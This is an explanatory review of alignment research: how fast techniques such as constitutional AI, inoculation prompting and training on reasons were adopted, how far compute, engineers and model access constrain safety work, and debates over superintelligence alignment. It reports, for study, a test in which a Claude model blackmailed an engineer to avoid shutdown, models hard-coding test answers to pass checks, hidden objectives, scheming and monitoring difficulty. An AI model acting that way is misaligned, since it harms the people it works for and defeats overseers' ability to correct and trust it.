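Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022 and released Claude, which it trained with the method, on 14 March 2023. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), a few companies had already been testing it for some months. The method probably could not have worked much sooner. Bai and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 438 questions that asked which of two answers was better, and the larger models scored higher. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would match reward models trained on human labels.

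### Teaching the rules themselves

Constitutional AI uses principles to shape the training data, but the model does not have to learn their text. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for reasoning models (models that write out their steps before answering), teaches the text directly. The model first answers prompts with the relevant safety rules included, and an AI judge keeps the answers that apply them well. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the rules. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, compares this to RLHF with an AI in place of the human labellers.

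OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) announced the method on 20 December 2024, but the o1 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), which OpenAI (2024) had updated on 5 December, already mentions it. Going by the published dates alone, the lag from publication to adoption is negative. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, so the idea appeared almost as soon as there was a model to use it on.

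Adoption of DPO, which needs no separate reward model, took somewhat longer. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023, and Meta used it in training Llama 3, which it released in April 2024.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Of the techniques in this history, inoculation prompting comes closest to a pure idea. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used training data that included programs that pass a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer, and added an instruction to every training prompt asking for this kind of cheating. Because the model was following instructions when it cheated, training was less likely to make cheating a general habit. When the instruction was removed after training, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same data without the instruction.

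Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in another paper from the same month, also with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. With the training instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked badly. They suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In the four cases where this could be measured, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it protected against it was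 between 0.57 and 0.90.

Both papers appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four months later, in February 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for that model.

Inoculation, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, required no new software, extra chips or extra labellers, and a team tuning its reward signal would be unlikely to arrive at it. The field seems to have lacked only the idea, and not for long, because the problem it treats was also new. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. In their control, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the effect went away. Tan and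 colleagues explain this control as an unrecognised case of inoculation.

Fast adoption is not evidence that the method works well. Developers must know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and Africa and Holmes cite work showing that the method protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The training instruction can also bring the unwanted behaviour back. When Africa and Holmes typed it into models trained with an improved version of the method, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned in most of their main tests. Their own version replaces the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. On one model trained on reckless sports advice, this cut the rate from 32 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but their version failed against flattery and harassment.

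### Training on reasons

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. One problem it covered was what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In a fictional test scenario, a model works through a company's emails, which show that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

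*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they had the model generate answers that also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

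Training was more efficient with data much less like the test, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice improved the score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The important step in preparing the data was the last one, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

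In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic used these techniques in every production model starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, six months after reporting the problem and six months before publishing the solution. Most of this is execution, if the test is whether a competent team would find it by trying things. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of the data was one of the most important parts of the work.

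Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling that test. Despite its perfect score, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their techniques would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that. In December 2026 Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly.

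### Three proposals that developers have not taken up

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) described a person and a robot as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to watch and learn, and the person a reason to teach it. Solving the game takes a lot of computation, because a joint strategy has to specify what the person would do under every possible reward function. With five actions and ten possible reward functions, the person has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible plans for a single step.

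Later researchers found methods that need less computation, and in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on these principles to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Training a general chatbot this way would also require a usable description of everything users might want.

Iterated amplification is another way to train a model on questions that are too hard for the supervisor. A person splits the question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program doing the splitting. In 2021 OpenAI used a similar method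 to summarise whole books with GPT-3. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries. The results were usually sensible but worse than summaries written by people.

No developer appears to have reported training a product by iterated amplification as its inventors described it. But one round of constitutional AI's first stage closely resembles it, since a model uses extra computation to improve an answer and is then trained to give the improved answer directly. It lacks only the human and the step of splitting a task into smaller ones. Whether this counts as adoption depends on how much of the original proposal has to be kept.

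*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether strong models trained on labels from weaker ones could outperform them. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance after the researchers modified the training rule. On the task closest to a product, training a reward model for ChatGPT, simple training on the weak labels recovered only about 10 per cent of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Developers can still find people to judge most outputs, so they have little reason to accept such a loss. The method has since been used more to test AI research agents than to train products.

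### The lags side by side

In the table, "proposed" means the first clear publication, even where a company had used the method privately before that.

| Technique | Proposed | Demonstrated | In deployed models | Main obstacle to demonstration; to deployment | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2012 | 2017 (games), 2020 (text) | 2022 | learning algorithms and doubts about cost; base models and labelling | Christiano and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
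| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | 2025 (Minecraft) | none reported | computing cost; no description of users' possible wishes | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Laidlaw and colleagues |
| Debate | 2018 | August 2026 | none reported | models' ability to argue, then tuning; simpler methods where answers are known | Irving and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues |
| Iterated amplification | 2018 | 2021 (in part) | none reported | base models; human labour and little demand | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei; OpenAI's book summaries |
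| Sparse autoencoders | 1996, or 2022 for superposition | 2023 | September 2025 (an audit using interpretability) | no clear problem statement; infrastructure and doubtful usefulness | Olshausen and Field; Elhage and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues; Nanda's talk |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 | base models; none evident | Bai and colleagues; Anthropic |
| DPO | May 2023 | May 2023 | April 2024 | none evident; testing at scale | Rafailov and colleagues; Meta |
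| Weak-to-strong generalisation | December 2023 | December 2023 (in part) | none reported | weak results on reward models; little demand | Burns and colleagues |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | by 5 December 2024 | no reasoning models; none evident | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | problem hardly known; sensitivity to wording | Wichers and colleagues; Tan and colleagues; Anthropic |
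| Training on reasons and constitutional documents | May 2026 | May 2026 | November 2025 | data quality; none evident | Kutasov and colleagues; Claude Opus 4.5's release |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | 2026 | February 2026 (an audit) | base models; false details | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

### What the fast methods have in common

The training methods that spread within a year all fit into developers' existing work. Constitutional AI changes who supplies the labels, inoculation prompting changes a line in the prompt, and DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF. A company could try any of them in its next training run and drop it if the results were bad. By contrast, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would have required a different kind of training.

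A technique that fits easily into existing training can still take years to be adopted. Debate works with ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no human labour when an AI does the judging, and researchers can measure whether it works on mathematics problems. Its adoption still took eight years, mainly because models had to become good enough to argue and judge.

Human labour slows adoption but doesn't necessarily prevent it. RLHF needed contractors, guidelines and constant checking, and OpenAI paid for all of it because customers clearly preferred the result. Constitutional AI removed part of that expense and made the assistant less evasive, so it would have appealed even to a company with no interest in safety. Iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation would mainly help later, when people can no longer check the work. Their success is also harder to measure. Anthropic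 could rerun its blackmail test after every change to the data, but no equivalent test shows whether a supervisor got the right answer to a question nobody can answer independently.

Developing a technique at a company that deploys models probably helps it get adopted. Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and the training on reasons all came from the companies that deployed them. However, OpenAI also produced debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation, which were not adopted, and DPO was adopted even though it came from a university.

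These advantages tend to occur together, and a dozen cases are too few to separate them. Still, they make fast adoption weaker evidence that the idea was what had been missing. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment were adopted quickly largely because their inventors thought of them about when models became capable enough. If someone had proposed them in 2018, the table would list them as slow cases, and people would cite them as evidence that execution was the limit. Inoculation prompting is a better example of a missing idea, because the models of 2022 could have followed such instructions, though there was less demand for it then.

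### Algorithms and data sets

The best-known attempt to measure lags covers AI as a whole. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Wissner-Gross, 2016), published by Edge, compared how old the algorithms and data sets behind six famous breakthroughs were at the time.

| Breakthrough | Years since the algorithm | Years since the data set |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
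| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at recognising objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The averages are 18.2 and 2.7 years, so the often-repeated "18 years and 3 years" is calculated correctly. Wissner-Gross suggested that data sets might have been the limiting factor, and that many useful algorithms had already been published but lacked the data they needed.

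The method favours that conclusion because it dates algorithms from a distant ancestor and data sets from their latest version. It counts GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old, starting from the first convolutional networks, but training a network as large as GoogLeNet depended on techniques that became prominent in 2012. The Atari player used a deep version of Q-learning that DeepMind introduced in 2013. Using those two dates lowers the average for algorithms to 10.8 years. Watson's data counts as one year old because its latest version dates from 2010, but Wikipedia, its best-known part, began in 2001. Using 2001 instead raises the average for data sets to 4.2 years. The ratio between the averages then falls from almost 7 to about 2.6.

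The tally also leaves out hardware, which mattered a great deal for Deep Blue and GoogLeNet. Its first case is doubtful, since Microsoft announced human-level recognition of conversational speech only in 2016. And people may build a data set because an algorithm finally seems ready for it, in which case a short lag would not show that a lack of data had been holding back progress.

Wissner-Gross also suggested that friendly data sets might be an easier route to friendly AI than friendly algorithms. Kutasov and colleagues' work gives this some support, because their largest improvements came from rewriting the training examples without changing the learning procedure.

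### Why the lags are hard to compare

The measured lag before adoption can depend heavily on the starting date. Inoculation prompting was adopted four months after the October papers, but about a year after Betley and colleagues' control experiment. Africa and Holmes mention older related methods, including one from 2019 that put control codes in front of training texts so that a model would associate each code with a style. Measured from that method, the lag is more than six years.

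Methods that nobody adopts are also easy to overlook. Africa and Holmes discuss at least half a dozen variations on inoculation prompting, including passwords, removable adapters and parameters that the developer deletes after training, but they report use in production only for the original. Someone who looked back from Claude Opus 4.6 would find the original, with a lag of four months, and might never hear of the variations. The three unused proposals described above are well known because prominent researchers wrote them, so they are not typical failures either.

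Recent ideas cause a further bias, because the slow ones have not been adopted yet and so are missing from the average. Suppose half of all useful methods always take one year to reach products and the other half always take ten. At the end of 2026, the methods from 2010 have all arrived, with an average lag of 5.5 years. Of the methods from 2023, only the quick ones have arrived, so their average lag is one year. Adoption seems to have become more than five times faster, even though the true lags have not changed.

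Measuring the share of methods that developers adopted within a fixed time avoids this error. None of the four techniques in the table from 2012 to 2018 reached a product within a year. Developers adopted six of the eight later techniques that quickly, if sparse autoencoders are dated from 2022, though one of the six was used only in an audit and two were in use before their developers published them. Part of the difference must be real, since there were no widely used AI assistants before 2022 to deploy techniques in. But most of the recent techniques are in the table because a developer wrote about using them. A fair comparison would start from every alignment method published in a given year, whether or not anyone used it, and nobody seems to have made one.

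## Has alignment research been short of compute, engineers or access to models?

Alignment teams have publicly asked for compute, engineers and access to models, and have sometimes received more. This makes it easier to tell the three apart, whereas a long lag does not show which part of execution was missing.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said it needed scientific breakthroughs, but also that many ideas had shown promise in early experiments,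 so the plan relied largely on execution.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to 20 per cent. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

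Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond, but Leike made the same complaint openly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", as CNN (2024) reported. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem had got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

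Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI had the processing power of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, roughly 17 times as much as two years earlier. That implies the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of those would be about 20,500, or 820 for each of the team's 25 or so members. This is only a rough guide, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 may have included chips it had not yet received.

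This was an enormous amount for the kind of alignment work that had already succeeded. An H100 can do about one petaflop/s at peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 20,500 of them could in principle repeat all the alignment training of the largest InstructGPT in about eleven minutes. But the Superalignment team wanted to automate research, which needs compute both to train the automated researcher and to run its experiments.

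One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. I would be cautious about concluding that it blocked progress.

The refused requests show that more compute would have let the team try more ideas, but nobody knows whether those ideas would have worked.

### Safety compute in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026.

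That is a much smaller share than 20 per cent, but it may be more compute, because the total has grown so fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic did the same, 6 per cent of its research compute was about 3 per cent of its total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 3 per cent of that is about 36,000, well above the 20,500 in OpenAI's promise. The 6 per cent figure covers a single week, though, and "safety work" probably includes much besides research on controlling superhuman systems.

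In August 2026 Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but gave no amount (quoted in the newsletter thezvi). The monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is the extra compute used to watch models while they work, and is unrelated to the promise of 2023.

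Public funding is much smaller. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund offering grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million of Amazon cloud computing credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". At $3 an hour per chip, £5 million would rent roughly 250 H100s for a year, about one-eightieth of the number in OpenAI's promise. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of around £450,000 each. The fund has closed to applications, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

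Some people now want rules that guarantee safety research a minimum share of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions one such proposal and models where the extra compute should come from. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Gan assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, so these results are not evidence that it does.

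We can't learn much yet from the increases at Anthropic and OpenAI either. Anthropic's alignment researchers published a lot in 2025 and 2026, but they also gained colleagues, better models and AI assistants in those years.

### Were engineers the shortage?

In late 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was holding back the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. GPT-3 had made it possible to run alignment experiments on a real, if weak, general-purpose system. Those experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people in the field had learned to manage projects of that size. The test Jones suggested for would-be applicants was whether they could write a substantial improvement to a major machine-learning library.

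Jones based the claim on experience of hiring and conversations with other employers, but did not count the projects that had stalled for lack of engineers or show what earlier hires had made possible. Jones also said that Anthropic drew no firm line between engineers and researchers, because even a prototype now took serious engineering. Some of the people it called engineers were therefore probably contributing ideas too.

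Plenty of people were interested. Around the same time, Redwood Research, another safety organisation, received about 500 applications for a machine-learning course with 30 places. Several readers told Jones that they were engineers but could not move to where the jobs were, and Anthropic required people to work in person. Anthropic was short of very good engineers who would live in the right city, rather than engineers in general.

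MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, later found a similar pattern of demand when it interviewed 31 people in the field about its hiring needs in early 2024. Employers most wanted "iterators", MATS's term for people who can run experiments quickly and judge what to try next. Employers had fewer openings for people who turn theory into new lines of research.

Employers in such surveys report what they lack given everything they already have, so their answers don't show that execution limits the field more than ideas do. In 2021 Anthropic had founders with a research programme and money for chips, so it noticed that it lacked engineers. A company with engineers but no programme would have reported a different shortage. In early 2023 OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people and struggled to find good researchers who worked on the problem. A year later the Superalignment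 team had about 25 people and was asking for chips. The two teams were not identical, but one would expect this change if relieving one shortage exposes the next.

Job advertisements are also biased towards execution. An employer can describe the engineer it wants, set a coding test and see within months whether the new hire is useful. Nobody can advertise for the person who will have the missing idea, because neither the employer nor the applicant knows who that is. A field that badly needed a new concept might therefore still advertise mostly engineering jobs.

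The shortage Jones described has probably eased. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but an organisation that in 2021 lacked only people to write software should be much less constrained now.

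### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

A refused request for chips would matter less if good researchers could get by with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers at AI companies can do so. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering wages, headcount, compute prices and compute use.

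They did not measure progress. They looked at how the companies' purchases changed as prices changed, using the formula

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, a company will use about six times as much compute per employee, since 2^2.58 is about 6. If σ is zero, it will not change the mix at all.

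In this first version, the estimate of σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another.

The second version addresses the objection that a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the training run of a leading model. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore added the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

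So the two answers come from the same purchases but differ in what they assume researchers are buying. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. The first uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ.

The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took it to be a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error would not affect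 σ, because the formula depends only on relative changes. But when estimates of the ratio for a single year differ by a factor of 27, it is hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. It drops to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020 and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but economists call inputs substitutes only when σ is above 1, and 0.89 is below that threshold. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, now consider the findings inconclusive.

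### Why alignment may be different

The calculation assumes that a company buys whatever mix of staff and compute does the job most cheaply. An alignment team inside a company cannot choose its mix that way. The Superalignment team had to take what OpenAI's managers gave it, so its ratio of chips to people reflected the managers' priorities and is weak evidence of how well one could replace the other.

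Many alignment experiments are also small, including the backflip experiment and the first work on superposition. Whitfill and Wu account for small experiments with a number, x, that represents how far researchers can extrapolate from them. If a result at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, x is 1,000, and the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand useful small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it doesn't affect their estimate of σ.

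In alignment, x must vary a lot with the question. A toy network was enough to show that superposition can happen. But Guan and Hou's models were too weak to reveal much about debate, and researchers can't learn how test awareness distorts an evaluation from a small model that never recognizes it is being tested. For questions like these, a thousand small experiments may teach researchers less than one on a capable model, however clever the researchers are.

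Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to find out. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Much more cheaply, it could ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These suggestions are about AI research in general, but the three questions would also work for alignment teams. Nobody seems to have published the answers.

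### What outsiders can and cannot do

Access to models differs from access to compute. A researcher with a large budget can rent chips, but cannot get the weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) of Claude or GPT if the developer keeps them private. The same is true of the data and software used to train the model.

A lot of good alignment research doesn't need a large AI company's compute, engineers or internal access to models. Li and colleagues proved their results about debate without training a model, and Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO at Stanford. Betley and colleagues did part of their work on insecure code by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, which let them train the model without access to its weights. Researchers can also download open-weight models and record their activations, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

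Outsiders are at a much greater disadvantage in explaining what a particular commercial model does. Anthropic's researchers needed both the unreleased model's activations and its training data to explain Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers. An outsider could have noticed the answers only after release, and by then the developer might have fixed the problem. Outsiders also have difficulty testing whether a new training method still works after everything else a developer does to a model before selling it. They can imitate the later stages of training on an open model, but they have to guess at many details.

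The 2025 auditing exercise is still the best test of how much access to models matters. Only one team lacked access to the model's activations and training data, and it was the only team that failed to find the model's hidden objective. One team is a small sample, and because it lacked both kinds of access, the result doesn't show which mattered more. But the exercise varied access directly, and no one has done the same for compute or engineers.

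Funders have found it easier to provide compute than access. The Alignment Project offers credits for using models through their developers' interfaces, but these credits don't give researchers access to a model's weights or training data. The UK AI Security Institute says its staff have priority access to leading models, which few academics have.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In October 2026 it announced that six staff members of the evaluation group METR had received employee-like access. Under the plan, evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as the share of compute that goes to safety. They may learn a lot about why alignment methods fail in production, but the purpose of their access is to check Anthropic's work. An academic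 who wanted to try a new training method would still need to find someone inside the company to run it.

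## Do the hardest problems need a new concept, or can they be met by building and testing?

More chips, engineers and access help only researchers who have an idea worth trying. Some people in the field think nobody has such an idea for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. They argue that present methods depend on people checking what a model does, so these methods will fail on systems whose work people cannot check. They consider this a conceptual failure that more engineering on the same methods could not fix, because nobody understands how such systems think. They add that hard scientific problems have usually been solved through a compelling insight, and they see none in alignment that is strong enough.

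If they are right, ideas are the binding constraint on the hard part of alignment, whatever engineering may do for chatbots.

### How much present methods depend on checking

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) explains why he is still very worried. When people can read a record of what a model did and see what is wrong, they know the right answer and can work towards it. A system smarter than they are may act in ways too complex for them to follow, and its faults may be too subtle for them to notice. Hubinger thinks the field has not encountered this problem yet. Reviewers sometimes need AI help with a transcript, but only because it is so long.

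Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, is much more hopeful but describes the difficulty in almost the same way. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", and that once they can't understand a model's actions, improving it will feel like raising the score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, places the limit of human checking earlier. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that AI has arguably passed the level where human supervision could keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. Developers have not seen much scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. Barak and Hubinger may have different limits in mind. A person might understand any single transcript but be unable to read a million of them. Honest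 models can help with the volume, but their success at that is little evidence that they can help check work no person could understand.

Barak also warns that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. By September, Mowshowitz (2026) was writing in *An Alien Mind* that it was alarming how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

### Building without a science of minds

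AI researchers once tried and failed to develop a theory of cognition. Their successors instead built powerful systems by training huge networks on vast amounts of data. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are poor without a science of artificial minds. He expects that a detailed look inside a language model would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks, and nothing close to caring about the goals its developers gave it.

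Soares says a theory is necessary because the most important test will come in conditions that nobody can reproduce beforehand. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Similarly, a country might test a future dictator, Bob, by letting him run a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. With a good theory of cognition, researchers could work out which test conditions would put an AI in the same state of mind as real power would, but the theory itself would be new and untested.

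Soares also expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities extend to many new areas but its alignment does not, and many existing safeguards break. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states MIRI's conclusion that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

Paul Christiano accepts part of this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that simple versions of learning from human evaluations may prove totally unworkable. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it could betray them too quickly for anyone to respond. But he thinks almost all the arguments for failure apply only to models above human level, and that it is unclear how far above. He considers it a completely open empirical question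 whether deceptive models will emerge despite simple countermeasures. In his view, the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify a probability of 90 per cent rather than 50.

He also thinks researchers have to build the basic solution before they can work productively on what it leaves unsolved. Much early alignment work addressed problems that RLHF solves, and would have been necessary only if learning from people had required an impractical number of human judgements. Theorists could not find out which problems would remain until someone built RLHF.

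In the same essay, Christiano responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano says that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers can build up to them in small steps, learning from each one.

The history of debate as an alignment method supports both sides. Google DeepMind's team got debate training to work much as Christiano would predict, by starting from ordinary reinforcement learning and fixing one fault after another. But experiments with human debaters exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which tuning could not remove. In this case, researchers learned where they lacked a concept by building, but they did not get the missing concept that way.

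Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also favours applied work, though he is more pessimistic than Christiano about known techniques. Even if all of these techniques worked in practice, he would not be confident of aligning a superintelligence that could compete with unaligned ones. Interpretability, for example, can at best give the clearest explanation a person could understand, and a network may rely on concepts that no person could understand.

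Shlegeris still thinks most of the remaining work will probably be applied. The field may need to align only slightly superhuman systems, which could then take over the research. Networks may learn concepts that people can follow. Putting a better theory into practice would probably require tools such as interpretability. He acknowledges that applied work could be wasted, the way a lot of computer vision research seems to have been once deep learning arrived.

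Shlegeris's forecast is about where the hours will go, not what limits progress. He says success requires both good approaches and the ability to make them work, which is the min case of the production function. Applied work could take up nine-tenths of the effort, and progress could still stall without the other tenth. He planned to scale up applied research while theorists looked for better ideas, so his plan depends on their finding some.

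### Compelling insights

In his LessWrong essay on compelling insights, Richard Ngo offers a test for ideas about hard problems. Someone with a real breakthrough should be able to show listeners that it would be a big insight if true, even if they are not convinced that it is. Einstein's idea that time is relative passes easily. Ngo finds a similar rule in the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. One sign is that the paper doesn't clearly outline how it overcomes the barriers that blocked earlier attempts.

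Ngo then applies the test to alignment proposals. One is to split a hard task into parts that people can judge, which offers little new insight because people already do this whenever they evaluate anything. The difficult part is saying how to split the task, and Ngo saw little progress there. None of the proposals seemed to Ngo powerful enough for the hard version of the problem. Machine-learning researchers are used to improving their results by loosely directed trial and error, but Ngo thinks this is misleading in alignment. Optimisation that makes a system more intelligent also tends to make it misaligned, and researchers who lack a strong insight will mostly find proposals whose flaws they can't see.

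The later prover-estimator debate partly addresses the complaint about splitting tasks. Its central idea is to ask the critic for probabilities instead of asking it to find the false step, which seems to pass Ngo's test. But it came from people who had spent years on earlier versions of debate, so it is hard to count as evidence for theory alone.

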